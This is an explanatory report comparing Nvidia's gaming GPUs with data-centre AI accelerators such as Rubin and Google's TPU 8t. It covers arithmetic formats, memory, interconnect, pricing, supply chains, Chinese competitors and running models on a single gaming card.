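Scientific programs usually use 64-bit or 32-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate more rounding, so they can use shorter numbers, which save memory, reduce data movement and need smaller multipliers. Halving the length of the numbers generally doubles the rate of calculation for a given amount of hardware.

Each reduction needed some adjustment. The usual 16-bit format can't represent very small numbers, so some corrections in training would round to zero. Google's bfloat16 format, which Nvidia adopted in 2020, covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. An 8-bit format followed in 2022 and a 4-bit one with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, announced in 2024. In that 4-bit format, a number can only be zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The chip multiplies each group of 16 numbers by a shared scale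 factor to give the values a useful range.

Gaming cards gained these formats at almost the same time. Nvidia's slides for the 2025 Hot Chips conference list 8-bit arithmetic in the consumer chips of 2022 and 4-bit arithmetic in those of 2025. Both classes can therefore perform the same kinds of calculation, but Nvidia's data-centre chips have far more of the circuits for them. Between the P100 and Rubin, the current data-centre GPU, the rate for 16-bit matrix arithmetic rose about 190-fold, while the rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose about twelvefold.

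### From one chip to a rack

The machines that print circuits can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining two large pieces so closely that programs treat them as one GPU. Rubin does the same, with 336 billion transistors made in TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The package also holds eight stacks of HBM4, the newest memory.

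Nvidia has also enlarged the group of GPUs that share a fast interconnect, from eight in the DGX-1 to 16 in a 2018 machine and 72 in a rack announced in 2024. The current version, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 CPUs and 20.7 terabytes of HBM. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that the system had shipped. Within the rack, each GPU can exchange 3 terabytes a second with the others. At that speed, sending ten gigabytes from one GPU to another takes about 7 milliseconds, compared with about 160 milliseconds over a gaming card's PCI Express connection.

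Large groups matter most for models that send each piece of text to a few specialised parts, or "experts". These may be on different chips, so every chip needs to reach every other one quickly. Google has built much larger groups with a different layout. Gupta and Mugazambi explain in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) that up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips form one system, each connected to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid.

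Accelerators have now begun to specialise for different tasks. Google's eighth generation consists of two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i mainly for inference. The 8i has three times as much fast on-chip memory as its predecessor. Its chips are also connected in a different pattern, so data needs at most seven steps to reach the farthest chip, compared with up to 16 in a grid of 1,024 chips. ServeTheHome reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that Google did not want to compromise on a single design, because circuits that sit idle during a task still take up space and power. Nvidia similarly offers a separate rack of Groq chips that works alongside the NVL72 to speed up inference.

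### How far apart are they now?

The GeForce RTX 5090, released in January 2025, is still Nvidia's top gaming card. The table below compares it with Rubin and the TPU 8t, using mostly the makers' specifications. The rates are dense, which means they count every multiplication. Nvidia often advertises higher figures that assume the chip can skip some zeros.

| | GeForce RTX 5090 | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU 8t |
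|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 1,676 trillion | 35,000 trillion | 12,600 trillion |
| 16-bit matrix operations per second | 210 trillion | 4,000 trillion | not stated |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations per second | 105 trillion | 130 trillion | not stated |
| Memory | 32 GB GDDR7 | 288 GB HBM4 | 216 GB HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s |
| Interconnect, both directions | 0.13 TB/s (PCI Express 5.0) | 3 TB/s (NVLink) | about 2.4 TB/s |
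| Chips in one fast-linked group | 1 | 72 | 9,600 |
| Power | 575 W | 2,300 W (reported) | not stated |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | about $55,000, plus $15,000 for HBM (estimates) | not stated |

Nvidia lists no power figure for a single Rubin GPU, so the table uses one reported by Tom's Hardware. At Rubin's launch in January 2026, Nvidia promised 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, but its current specification is lower. NAND Research puts the TPU 8i's interconnect speed at 19.2 terabits a second, twice that of the previous generation. Google says the 8t's interconnect speed also doubled, so the two should be about equal.

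The Rubin price is an estimate by analysts at the investment firm Bernstein for a complete rack in 2027, reported in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* (Zafar, 2026). *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (卜) gives a fuller breakdown, which puts the rack's power at 220 kilowatts and lists the GPUs and their HBM as separate costs.

The largest gaps are in interconnect speed and matrix arithmetic, where Rubin is about 23 and 20 times faster, respectively. Rubin also has nine times the memory and nearly 11 times the memory bandwidth. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which games use heavily, it is only about a quarter faster. In 1994 a PC was only about a fifth slower than a Digital workstation in floating-point arithmetic.

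Part of the gap in matrix arithmetic comes from timing, since the RTX 5090 is almost two years older. The data-centre GPU of its own generation ran at about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, six times the card's rate. A successor to the RTX 5090 might therefore narrow the gap for a while, but TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* suggests buyers will have to wait. The interconnect gap is a longer trend. NVLink was five times as fast as PCI Express in 2016 and has improved much more since then.

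The price gap is smaller when measured against peak speed. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 cost $1.19 for each trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with about $2.00 for Rubin including its memory. But hardly anyone can still buy the card at that price. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported that the cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200 in September 2026. Even at $5,000, the card costs about $3.00 per trillion operations per second, which is more than Rubin. These figures leave out the rest of the computer, which is a large expense for Rubin.

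### Differences that come from physics and cost

The gap in memory bandwidth comes mainly from the number of data wires. The RTX 5090 has 512, each carrying 28 billion bits a second, according to Nvidia's paper on its consumer Blackwell chips. Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks have 16,384 in total, so each wire needs to carry only about 9 billion bits a second, which also saves energy. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so a gaming card could match Rubin's bandwidth only by adopting the same kind of memory and packaging.

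Manufacturers can put HBM in gaming cards, as AMD did between 2015 and 2019. One, the Radeon VII, had 16 gigabytes and cost $699. AMD then returned to ordinary graphics memory, which is cheaper. HBM's cost is now a much greater obstacle. Bernstein's analysts put HBM4 at $16.60 a gigabyte in June 2026 and expected about $53 by 2027. Even at the lower price, Rubin's 288 gigabytes would cost about $4,800, more than twice the launch price of an entire RTX 5090.

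Silicon area is expensive too. The RTX 5090's chip covers 750 square millimetres, close to the limit for a single piece of silicon, and part of that area is for ray tracing, textures and video. A much larger GPU would need two pieces and the packaging to join them. Nvidia's data-centre chips leave out much of the graphics hardware to make room for matrix units and links between chips, so they would make poor gaming cards even if they were cheap.

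Power is another limit, because an ordinary American wall socket supplies at most 1,800 watts, less than a single Rubin reportedly uses. The NVL72 needs liquid cooling and an electrical supply that few buildings other than data centres have. Rubin does, however, perform about five times as many 4-bit operations per watt as the RTX 5090.

### Differences that Nvidia chose

Other differences exist because Nvidia wants to sell different products to different customers, and memory size is the clearest example. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* explains that the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a card for professionals, use the same GB202 chip. The professional card has slightly more of the chip's units switched on and 96 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the gaming card. Extra memory costs money, but nothing in the chip limits a gaming card to 32 gigabytes.

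Nvidia also appears to limit the speed of the arithmetic that training uses most. When a chip adds up thousands of products of 16-bit numbers, it can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits. Training usually needs 32, because rounding would otherwise erase small contributions. The RTX 5090 performs 419 trillion operations per second with a 16-bit total but exactly half as many with a 32-bit one. Its 8-bit rate also halves, from 838 trillion to 419 trillion. But its 4-bit rate with a 32-bit total is 1,676 trillion, exactly twice the higher 8-bit rate. The limit is almost certainly a choice, since the chip can evidently keep 32-bit totals at full speed, and Nvidia's professional card of the previous generation did so at 16 bits with the same chip as the RTX 4090.

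Connections between gaming cards have become worse in some respects since AlexNet. The GeForce RTX 3090 of 2020 had an NVLink connector, but Nvidia removed it from the RTX 4090 in 2022. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB* lists the card's multi-GPU technology as "Not Available". Nvidia's driver for the RTX 4090 also blocked cards from directly accessing each other's memory, which the Toronto group had relied on. In 2024 a small company, tiny corp, published a modified driver that restored this access.

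The most explicit restriction is a clause Nvidia added to the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers around the end of 2017. It prohibited "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing (The Register, 2018). According to bit-tech, customers had begun filling data centres with GeForce cards instead of the more expensive Tesla products. Nvidia said it had not designed the cards for data centres, but Data Center Dynamics noted that many people saw the change as a way to protect Tesla sales.

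Nvidia's explanation has some merit, since the fans on a gaming card suit a roomy PC case better than a tightly packed server. But the exception for blockchain is hard to reconcile with it, because cryptocurrency miners ran the cards day and night in the same tightly packed conditions. The current licence, dated February 2025, keeps the ban, drops the exception and does not define a data centre. The clause applies to the driver, and a card in a data centre works normally whether or not its owner has complied.

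Nvidia could lift some of these restrictions much faster than others. It could change the licence in a day and the driver in a few weeks, but more memory or a new connector would require a new product. Such limits can also fail by accident. In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a software limit on Ethereum mining, and a test driver it published the following month removed the limit.

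A restriction can also become permanent. Nvidia deliberately made the GTX 580 perform 64-bit arithmetic more slowly than its chip could. Today's consumer chips have so few 64-bit units that they perform 64-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of the 32-bit rate, and no driver could remove that limit.

If Nvidia reversed all the product decisions that limit its gaming cards, a gaming card could have 96 gigabytes of memory, twice its present 16-bit training rate and a modest link to other cards. Rubin would then have three times the card's memory instead of nine times, and about ten times its 16-bit rate instead of 19 times. Rubin would keep its full advantage in memory bandwidth and most of its advantage in interconnect speed. These decisions make gaming cards noticeably worse for AI, but AI chips would still be far ahead without them.

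### What they still share

Nvidia treats its gaming and data-centre chips as branches of one family. Both kinds of Blackwell chip have Tensor Cores, the same short number formats and the same basic building block, which contains 128 ordinary arithmetic units. Both also run CUDA, so a researcher can write and test a program on a gaming PC and then move it to a data centre. In 1990, a programmer could not write and test a workstation program on a PC in this way.

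Ordinary CUDA code runs on both gaming and data-centre chips, but a program tuned for top speed on one may need substantial rewriting for the other. To get full speed from the H100's matrix units, a programmer has to make groups of 128 threads work together, using instructions that gaming cards of the same period lacked. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips also have matrix instructions that the consumer Blackwell chips don't.

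Google's TPUs do not run CUDA, but they share some higher-level software with GPUs. Most researchers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which translates the code into instructions for a particular chip. In April 2026 Google was testing a version of PyTorch that runs existing models directly on TPUs.

Raja Koduri, who has designed graphics processors for AMD, Apple and Intel, argues in Tom's Hardware's *'GPUs still rule' asserts graphics guru Raja Koduri* that this common heritage gives GPUs a lasting advantage. He says the purpose of purpose-built chips "is not stable", because AI involves more than multiplying matrices and its methods keep changing. GPUs also have two decades of work behind their memory management and debugging tools, which makers of new chips often leave to programmers. Koduri is on the board of Tenstorrent, which makes custom AI chips, so he was not simply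 promoting his own interests.

His argument identifies a limit to specialisation, and it fits Thompson and Spanuth's condition that a task must stay the same long enough to repay the cost of a chip. But it is about custom chips that compete with GPUs, and Rubin is a GPU. Nvidia has kept its accelerators programmable while giving them memory, links and matrix units that no gaming card has. Google's progress since the first TPU also suggests that matrix multiplication has been stable enough to justify eight generations of hardware.

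Gaming cards and accelerators also share a manufacturer, TSMC, which makes the chips for the RTX 5090, Rubin and, according to NAND Research, the TPU 8t. The RTX 5090 uses a somewhat older process than the other two, but Nvidia can still shift its orders from gaming chips to accelerators when accelerators earn more.

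## Do today's economics push AI chips towards commodity hardware or away from it?

PCs overtook workstations partly because far more people bought them, which gave Intel more money to spend on each new processor. But Nvidia now gets most of its revenue from specialised data-centre hardware. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue (about 93 per cent), and everything else, including gaming cards, brought in about $8.2 billion, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

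### Who pays for the designs

Ten years earlier, most of Nvidia's revenue came from gamers. NVIDIA (2016) reported revenue of $1.40 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2016. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Reports Q4 2017 And Fiscal 2017 Results* attributes $810 million of this to gaming products and only $97 million to data-centre products. The table compares those years with the two latest quarters, and its July figures come from NVIDIA (2026).

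| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data centres | Data-centre share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | $1.40 billion | $0.10 billion | 7% | $1.30 billion |
| January 2017 | $2.17 billion | $0.30 billion | 14% | $1.88 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | 92% | $7.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 93% | $8.2 billion |

Between the first and last rows, data-centre revenue grew about 1,100-fold and all other revenue about sixfold. In its annual report for the year to January 2016, NVIDIA said it based all its processors on a single graphics architecture. Early AI customers therefore benefited from design work that gamers had mostly paid for.

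A company funds chip design from *N*(*p* − *m*), where *N* is the number of chips it sells, *p* is the price of each and *m* is the production cost of each. Intel beat the workstation makers because it sold so many chips. Nvidia's accelerators earn their money more from high prices. Bernstein estimates that one Rubin GPU costs $55,000, as much as 27 gaming cards at $2,000 each, so accelerators can supply most of the money even if Nvidia sells more gaming cards.

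Nvidia spent $7.05 billion on research and development in the July 2026 quarter, equal to 8 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Its other revenue, $7.2 billion, came from its edge computing division, which covers cars and robots as well as PCs. If that division earned the company's average gross margin of 75 per cent, it had about $5.4 billion left after production costs, too little to pay for the research.

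A company that sold only gaming cards would not need all this research, since some of it goes into racks, networks and server processors. Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2016 are a fairer guide to how much spending gaming sales could support. Operating expenses, including research, were $2.06 billion that year, or 41 per cent of revenue. At that ratio, the edge computing division could support about $3 billion of expenses a quarter, compared with the $8.4 billion that Nvidia spent. That would still be enough to develop good graphics cards, but accelerator designers would have far more money.

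Sales of gaming cards don't have to cover the full cost of developing them, because Nvidia reuses much of its data-centre work in them. Nvidia has also announced RTX Spark, a chip for Windows PCs that runs all its CUDA software. Technology used to pass from gaming cards to accelerators, but now it mostly moves in the opposite direction. This means the two kinds of chip still share technology, but Nvidia has little reason to let the cheaper gaming cards catch up with accelerators.

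### Factories, packaging and memory

Accelerators depend on a few suppliers at almost every stage. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* collects estimates for most of these stages, and *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the combined share of the three big memory makers.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Estimated share |
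|---|---|---|
| Design of GPUs for AI | Nvidia | over 80% (2025) |
| Contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips | TSMC | about 90% (2024) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Memory chips of the ordinary kind (DRAM) and HBM | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | 95% (2026) |
| HBM alone | SK Hynix | over 50% (2025) |

TSMC's leaders said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. ASML's two main competitors in lithography, Nikon and Canon, have not managed to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine. ASML depends on a few specialist suppliers. It has bought some of them and owns 24.9 per cent of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics.

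Gaming cards also need advanced chip factories, but they do not need HBM or the packaging that joins it to the processor. The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive*, a trade-press analysis, argues that companies can get enough processors from the factories but struggle to get the memory, the packaging and the electricity to run them. In November 2026 Nvidia said it planned to expand manufacturing with partners that include the packaging companies Amkor and Siliconware, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Packaging capacity may therefore spread to more companies sooner than the most advanced chipmaking does.

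Nvidia can also reserve supplies years ahead. Its supply commitments have reached $390 billion, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. At the October 2026 rate, Nvidia's revenue outside data centres would take about 12 years to reach that sum, so no company that sold only gaming cards could promise suppliers so much.

Scarcity has begun to raise Nvidia's own costs. The company expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the quarter to January 2027. Rising costs have also led it to revise its prices for the following financial year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

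### Memory moves from PCs to data centres

The memory market provides the clearest evidence that AI is taking resources from consumer products. HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, so manufacturers can use much of the same production capacity to make either HBM or memory for PCs and phones. CSIS reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all acknowledge favouring HBM. It cites estimates that data centres will take 50 to 70 per cent of all memory chips produced in 2026.

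Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 369 per cent more than a year earlier. The amount of memory shipped rose only about 4 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 per cent. Samsung's memory business earned record profits while its phone division made a loss.

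PC owners pay these prices directly. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that a 32-gigabyte kit of current PC memory cost an average of 363 per cent more than a year earlier. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, reports that graphics cards have become more expensive for the same reason. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 256 gigabits. At DRAM's earlier price of 20 to 30 cents a gigabit, that much memory would have cost about $64. At the current average of $1.90, it would cost about $490. Graphics memory has its own price, but the comparison shows why manufacturers hesitate to put more of it on a gaming card.

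There is less evidence about processor factories. According to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 investor call, Nvidia's managers named foundries, memory, power and financing among the limits on supply. This does not show that accelerators have displaced gaming chips at TSMC.

AI companies are also buying more of the memory that PCs use. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents run many ordinary programs, so they need standard servers as well as accelerators. Part of the AI boom therefore runs on commodity hardware, but PC makers do not benefit because they have to compete with much richer buyers for the same chips.

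High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is becoming less of a commodity. The OECD reports that new generations of HBM now follow each other so quickly that it is hard for industry standards to keep up, and that customers such as Nvidia use custom versions. A Counterpoint analyst said more broadly that "AI has turned memory from a commodity into a valuable scarce resource", but a standard chip that works in any computer is still a commodity when it is scarce and expensive. Burke and colleagues add that memory makers are signing larger and longer contracts with fewer customers, which leaves less for anyone who buys at short notice.

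The shortage will probably last for years. Samsung's finance chief expects it to deepen in 2027 and supplies to stay tight through 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026). The head of SK Hynix thinks demand could still exceed supply in 2030. Both companies make memory, so they profit from high prices and from customers who fear a shortage, but new factories do take at least two years to build and equip, as CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* explains.

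### What a fall in AI spending would change

All this depends on AI companies continuing to spend. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast growth of about 70 per cent for its next financial year, compared with the 44 per cent analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). It raised the forecast in November. But Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers now total $540 billion, more than a year's revenue at the October rate, so it would suffer badly if its customers stopped buying.

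Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton University's technology policy clinic, sees a precedent in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers lent money to their own customers, and many of the loans went bad when 47 local telephone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. His *Lifespan of AI Chips* calculated in October 2025 that Nvidia's investments and financing commitments equalled 67 per cent of its annual revenue, whereas loans by the equipment maker Lucent had reached 24 per cent of its revenue. The comparison depends largely on one deal, because most of Nvidia's total was an investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI that it had announced the month before and not yet carried out.

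Even a severe crash would not quickly restore the conditions of the 1990s. Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have to fall by 92 per cent to equal its revenue from everything else. If it fell by half, it would still be more than six times as large. Nvidia would have less to spend, but accelerator sales would still fund most of the design work.

A crash would have a larger effect on the scarce inputs. If memory makers had built factories for demand that disappeared, HBM could become cheap. Howell (2026) identifies overcapacity as a risk in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. AMD once sold gaming cards with HBM, and a glut might bring HBM back to them. That would narrow the largest physical gap between the two kinds of chip. Memory makers are wary of expanding too fast, which makes a glut less likely but prolongs the shortage.

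### How long do accelerators last?

Data-centre owners will sell or scrap their old accelerators. How many reach other buyers depends partly on how long the chips remain useful, and estimates differ widely. Kshirsagar puts their useful life at one to three years, although companies depreciate them over five or six. He cites an unnamed Google architect who said that GPUs working 60 to 70 per cent of the time survive one to two years, or three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. He also argues that a chip can become obsolete while it still works, since Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100.

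Suppose a company spends $40 billion on computing hardware that lasts three years. The hardware costs about $13 billion a year, but if the company assumes in its accounts that it will last six years, it records less than $7 billion a year. Kshirsagar thinks this lets the largest companies offer AI services below their real cost while they win customers.

Nvidia's managers, by contrast, said in November 2025 that customers were fully using their existing GPUs, including the Ampere generation. Nvidia introduced Ampere in 2020 but sold it for several years, so many of those chips were probably less than five years old, though still well past the one or two years that the Google architect expected. His estimate is hard to reconcile with large numbers of working Ampere chips, unless owners had already replaced many that failed.

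The evidence against obsolescence is weaker, because Nvidia's managers were describing a shortage. When customers can't get enough new chips, an old one is worth running even if it uses far more electricity for the same work. After a crash, customers could choose newer chips at lower prices, and the old ones might not earn enough to cover their electricity. Accelerators probably last longer than three years physically, but how long they're worth running depends on the market.

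If old accelerators did reach the market in large numbers, they would spread AI computing without turning AI chips into PC hardware. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia GPUs by 2025, mostly H100s at about $30,000 each. At full speed, that many H100s could perform about two and a half times the operations per second at which the 2023 executive order would have required a cluster's owner to report it. A used H100 can still do everything it could do when it was new, so it would suit a buyer who only needs a fixed level of performance. Kshirsagar argues that three-year-old chips would not help a newcomer compete with companies that run the latest ones, but this buyer would not have to compete with them.

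Newer machines will be harder to reuse. Some H100s are cards that fit into standard servers, but Rubin GPUs in an NVL72 depend on the rack for cooling, power and links to the other chips. A small buyer would need most of the rack, and a building that can power it.

### Portable software and standard links

CUDA protects Nvidia much as each workstation maker's software once protected its processor. The OECD describes it as in effect the industry standard, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called it the "operating system" for AI. The company Modular and others have tried to reproduce CUDA's functions with open software that runs on other makers' chips. Google's work on running PyTorch programs directly on TPUs has a similar aim.

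Governments could speed this up. Antitrust authorities once required IBM to let rival mainframes run its software, and The Next Platform suggests they might make Nvidia do the same with CUDA, or allow exact copies of its GPUs. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. Nvidia says the deal will make AI more open, but it would also give the company more influence over the software that developers use with every kind of chip.

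Unix made workstation software portable, which eventually helped users move to cheaper PCs. Portable AI software would help users leave Nvidia, but the cheaper alternative for large models would usually be another accelerator, such as a TPU. Even with perfect software, a gaming card would have too little memory for these models and slow links to other cards.

The links between accelerators are becoming more standard. In April 2025, a group that includes AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft published UALink, an open specification for these links. Nvidia has responded by opening part of its own system through a programme called NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their custom chips to Nvidia's racks. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was working on this with the chip designer MediaTek.

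Standard connections let separate companies compete to supply each part of a PC, and the same could happen inside an AI rack. AI chips would then be commodity hardware in one sense, because any data centre could buy compatible parts from several makers. But the chips would still cost tens of thousands of dollars, need liquid cooling and be useless for games, so officials could tell them apart from PC parts as easily as before. Prices and profits would probably fall, leaving less money for new designs.

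Cheap inference chips are also a bigger threat to Nvidia's profits than to the distinction between the classes. Some analysts expect demand for custom chips to grow as companies spend more on inference, because inference is simpler than training and its customers care more about speed and cost. Several start-ups have designed inference chips, but the OECD found that none had won a significant market share. One of them, Groq, now supplies technology to Nvidia, whose Groq 3 LPX inference chip was in full production by August 2026. These chips are more specialised than GPUs, so if they succeed they will move AI hardware further from the PC.

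### More designers, the same factories

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own AI chips, and OpenAI is developing an inference chip called Titan with the chip company Broadcom. So more companies now design AI chips, even as accelerators have become less like gaming cards.

Nvidia's profits give these companies a strong reason to try. With a gross margin of 75 per cent, only a quarter of what a customer pays covers production. If a custom design costs *D* and saves *s* for each Nvidia chip it replaces, it pays for itself after replacing

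*N* = *D*/*s*

chips. OECD puts the cost of designing a chip at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a design costs $500 million and saves $20,000 a chip, it pays for itself after 25,000 chips. Three of Google's largest TPU systems would contain more than that. A university or a small company could never reach that number, but a large cloud company can do so with a single data centre.

The OECD observed that companies had typically offered their custom chips only through their own cloud services. But those services now reach some of Nvidia's largest potential customers. According to The Next Platform, Anthropic and Meta use data centres full of TPUs, and Anthropic and OpenAI use Amazon's Trainium chips. It also says Elon Musk's companies are promising to build their own accelerator only to get cheaper GPUs.

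The Next Platform compares the cloud companies to the old Unix vendors, such as Sun, Digital and HP, because both combine their own hardware and system software in one product. It also warns that cheaper platforms always undercut established ones, and expects the market to support more than one AI platform but not dozens. The comparison fits because each cloud company has to support its own chip with its own software, and some will probably give up, as most Unix vendors did.

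But the cloud companies differ from the Unix vendors in three ways. Google runs its own services on TPUs, so it has a very large customer that will not leave for a rival, whereas Sun had to persuade many separate customers to buy SPARC workstations. Cloud customers also rent computing by the hour and may not care which chip they use. Most importantly, the Unix vendors faced the PC, which was cheaper and had a hundred times the sales, and the TPU now has no such competitor. If another platform does undercut Nvidia, it will more likely be a data-centre chip than a PC.

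The new designers add little diversity further down the supply chain, because nearly all of them depend on TSMC for manufacturing and on the same three companies for HBM. Samsung has built up its advanced factories partly by seeking orders for custom chips, and Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States. Either could eventually take a larger share. For now, a government that wants to influence accelerators has to deal with more companies than in 2020 if it works through designers, but still very few if it works through manufacturers.

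### Do AI methods change too quickly for custom chips?

The growth of AI agents lends some support to Raja Koduri's argument that AI work changes too much for purpose-built chips. Agents suddenly increased demand for ordinary processors and memory, a demand that faster matrix units could not have met. Nvidia now sells a server processor, Vera, that it describes as the first designed for agents. A company that made only chips for one kind of calculation would have missed this business.

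Tom's Hardware suggested that the custom chips of Amazon, Google, Graphcore, Microsoft and Tesla probably proved Koduri right. That was fair for Graphcore, a British start-up whose chips never attracted many customers, but it looks wrong for Google and Amazon, since leading AI developers now use their chips for serious work.

The risk depends on how narrow a chip is and how soon it pays for itself. A TPU can run almost any model that consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so new models rarely make it useless. A chip with one model fixed in its circuits could become worthless when a better model appears. Designers release new accelerators every year or two. A cloud company that recovers its design cost within one cycle needs AI methods to stay fairly stable for only a few years. If the methods then change, it can adapt the next chip.

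Koduri is therefore persuasive about the narrowest inference chips but much less so about custom accelerators in general. He also expects GPUs to give way eventually to a new architecture that develops from what engineers have learned from them. A change in AI methods would help commodity hardware only if the new methods no longer needed fast memory and links between many chips. The growth of agents has not removed that need, because an agent still relies on a large model running on accelerators.

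### Chinese accelerators

China could add new manufacturers as well as new designers. Huawei had an estimated 28 per cent of the Chinese market for AI accelerators in 2025, compared with Nvidia's 54 per cent, and Alibaba and Baidu have their own designs. Nvidia's position has weakened since. In the quarter to October 2025, it sold only about $50 million worth of the H20, the accelerator it had designed for China. Nvidia blamed political tensions and stronger Chinese competition. A year later, its forecast included no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

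Factories are the main limit on China's AI chip output. Export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of the country, so SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, makes advanced chips on older machines. It has to expose the finest layers several times, which takes longer and leaves more faulty chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. CoreWeave alone had bought more Nvidia GPUs than that. Huawei's output has probably grown since then, but it started far behind Nvidia's.

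Huawei's chips are also slower. In September 2025 it announced the Ascend 950 series for 2026, rated at 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is slightly faster than an RTX 5090, but Rubin is more than 17 times as fast as the Ascend. Unlike the gaming card, Huawei's chip has fast links to other Ascend chips. Huawei planned to connect 8,192 of them in one system, which would have about the same peak 4-bit speed as 470 Rubin GPUs, or six and a half NVL72 racks. Such a system needs far more chips, space and electricity for the same work, but a country with plenty of power and no access to Rubin may accept that.

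Memory may be as serious a constraint as processors. CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, already supplies Huawei, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that emerging Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily in new capacity. The Next Platform expects China eventually to combine modest processors with memory it can make itself, such as stacks of the low-power memory used in phones. It could then link large numbers of these processors to make up for their lower speed.

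A protected home market could pay for much of this development. Huang estimated in November 2025 that China was worth about $50 billion a year to a supplier of data-centre processors. If Chinese companies received that amount and spent 8 per cent of it on research, in line with Nvidia's ratio, they would have $4 billion a year for research. That is about a seventh of Nvidia's current research spending but twice its total operating expenses in the year to January 2016, when it was already the leading maker of GPUs for AI. Chinese designers can therefore afford to keep improving their accelerators. SMIC and CXMT will find it harder to make enough of them, because they need more than money to get the machines that TSMC uses.

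## How much frontier AI work can commodity hardware do?

One gaming card can run a fairly capable model if the model fits into the card's small memory. The main obstacle to frontier training on gaming cards is the slow links between them.

### Running a model on one card

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters, so it works quickly only if they are in its own memory. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each takes up

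*M* = *P* × *b*/8

bytes. Developers often publish 16-bit parameters, but users can round them to 4 bits with a fairly small loss of quality. At 4 bits, 32 billion parameters need 16 GB, which fits into the 32 GB of an RTX 5090 gaming card. A trillion parameters need 500 GB. They would fill 16 of these cards, while two of Nvidia's Rubin data-centre GPUs could hold them.

The card must also hold a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, allows about 7 GB for the cache at 8,000 tokens, 2 GB for other software and slightly over half a byte per parameter. On these assumptions, the RTX 5090 can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters, and the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, can run models of up to about 27 billion. But models that reason at length before answering can produce 20,000 tokens, which increases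 the cache to about 16 GB and lowers the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters.

Within those limits, a gaming card is fast enough for one person. It can read 16 GB of parameters in about 9 milliseconds, which allows up to 110 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads. A data-centre GPU can still produce each answer more cheaply because it serves many users at once, applying each parameter it reads to all their requests.

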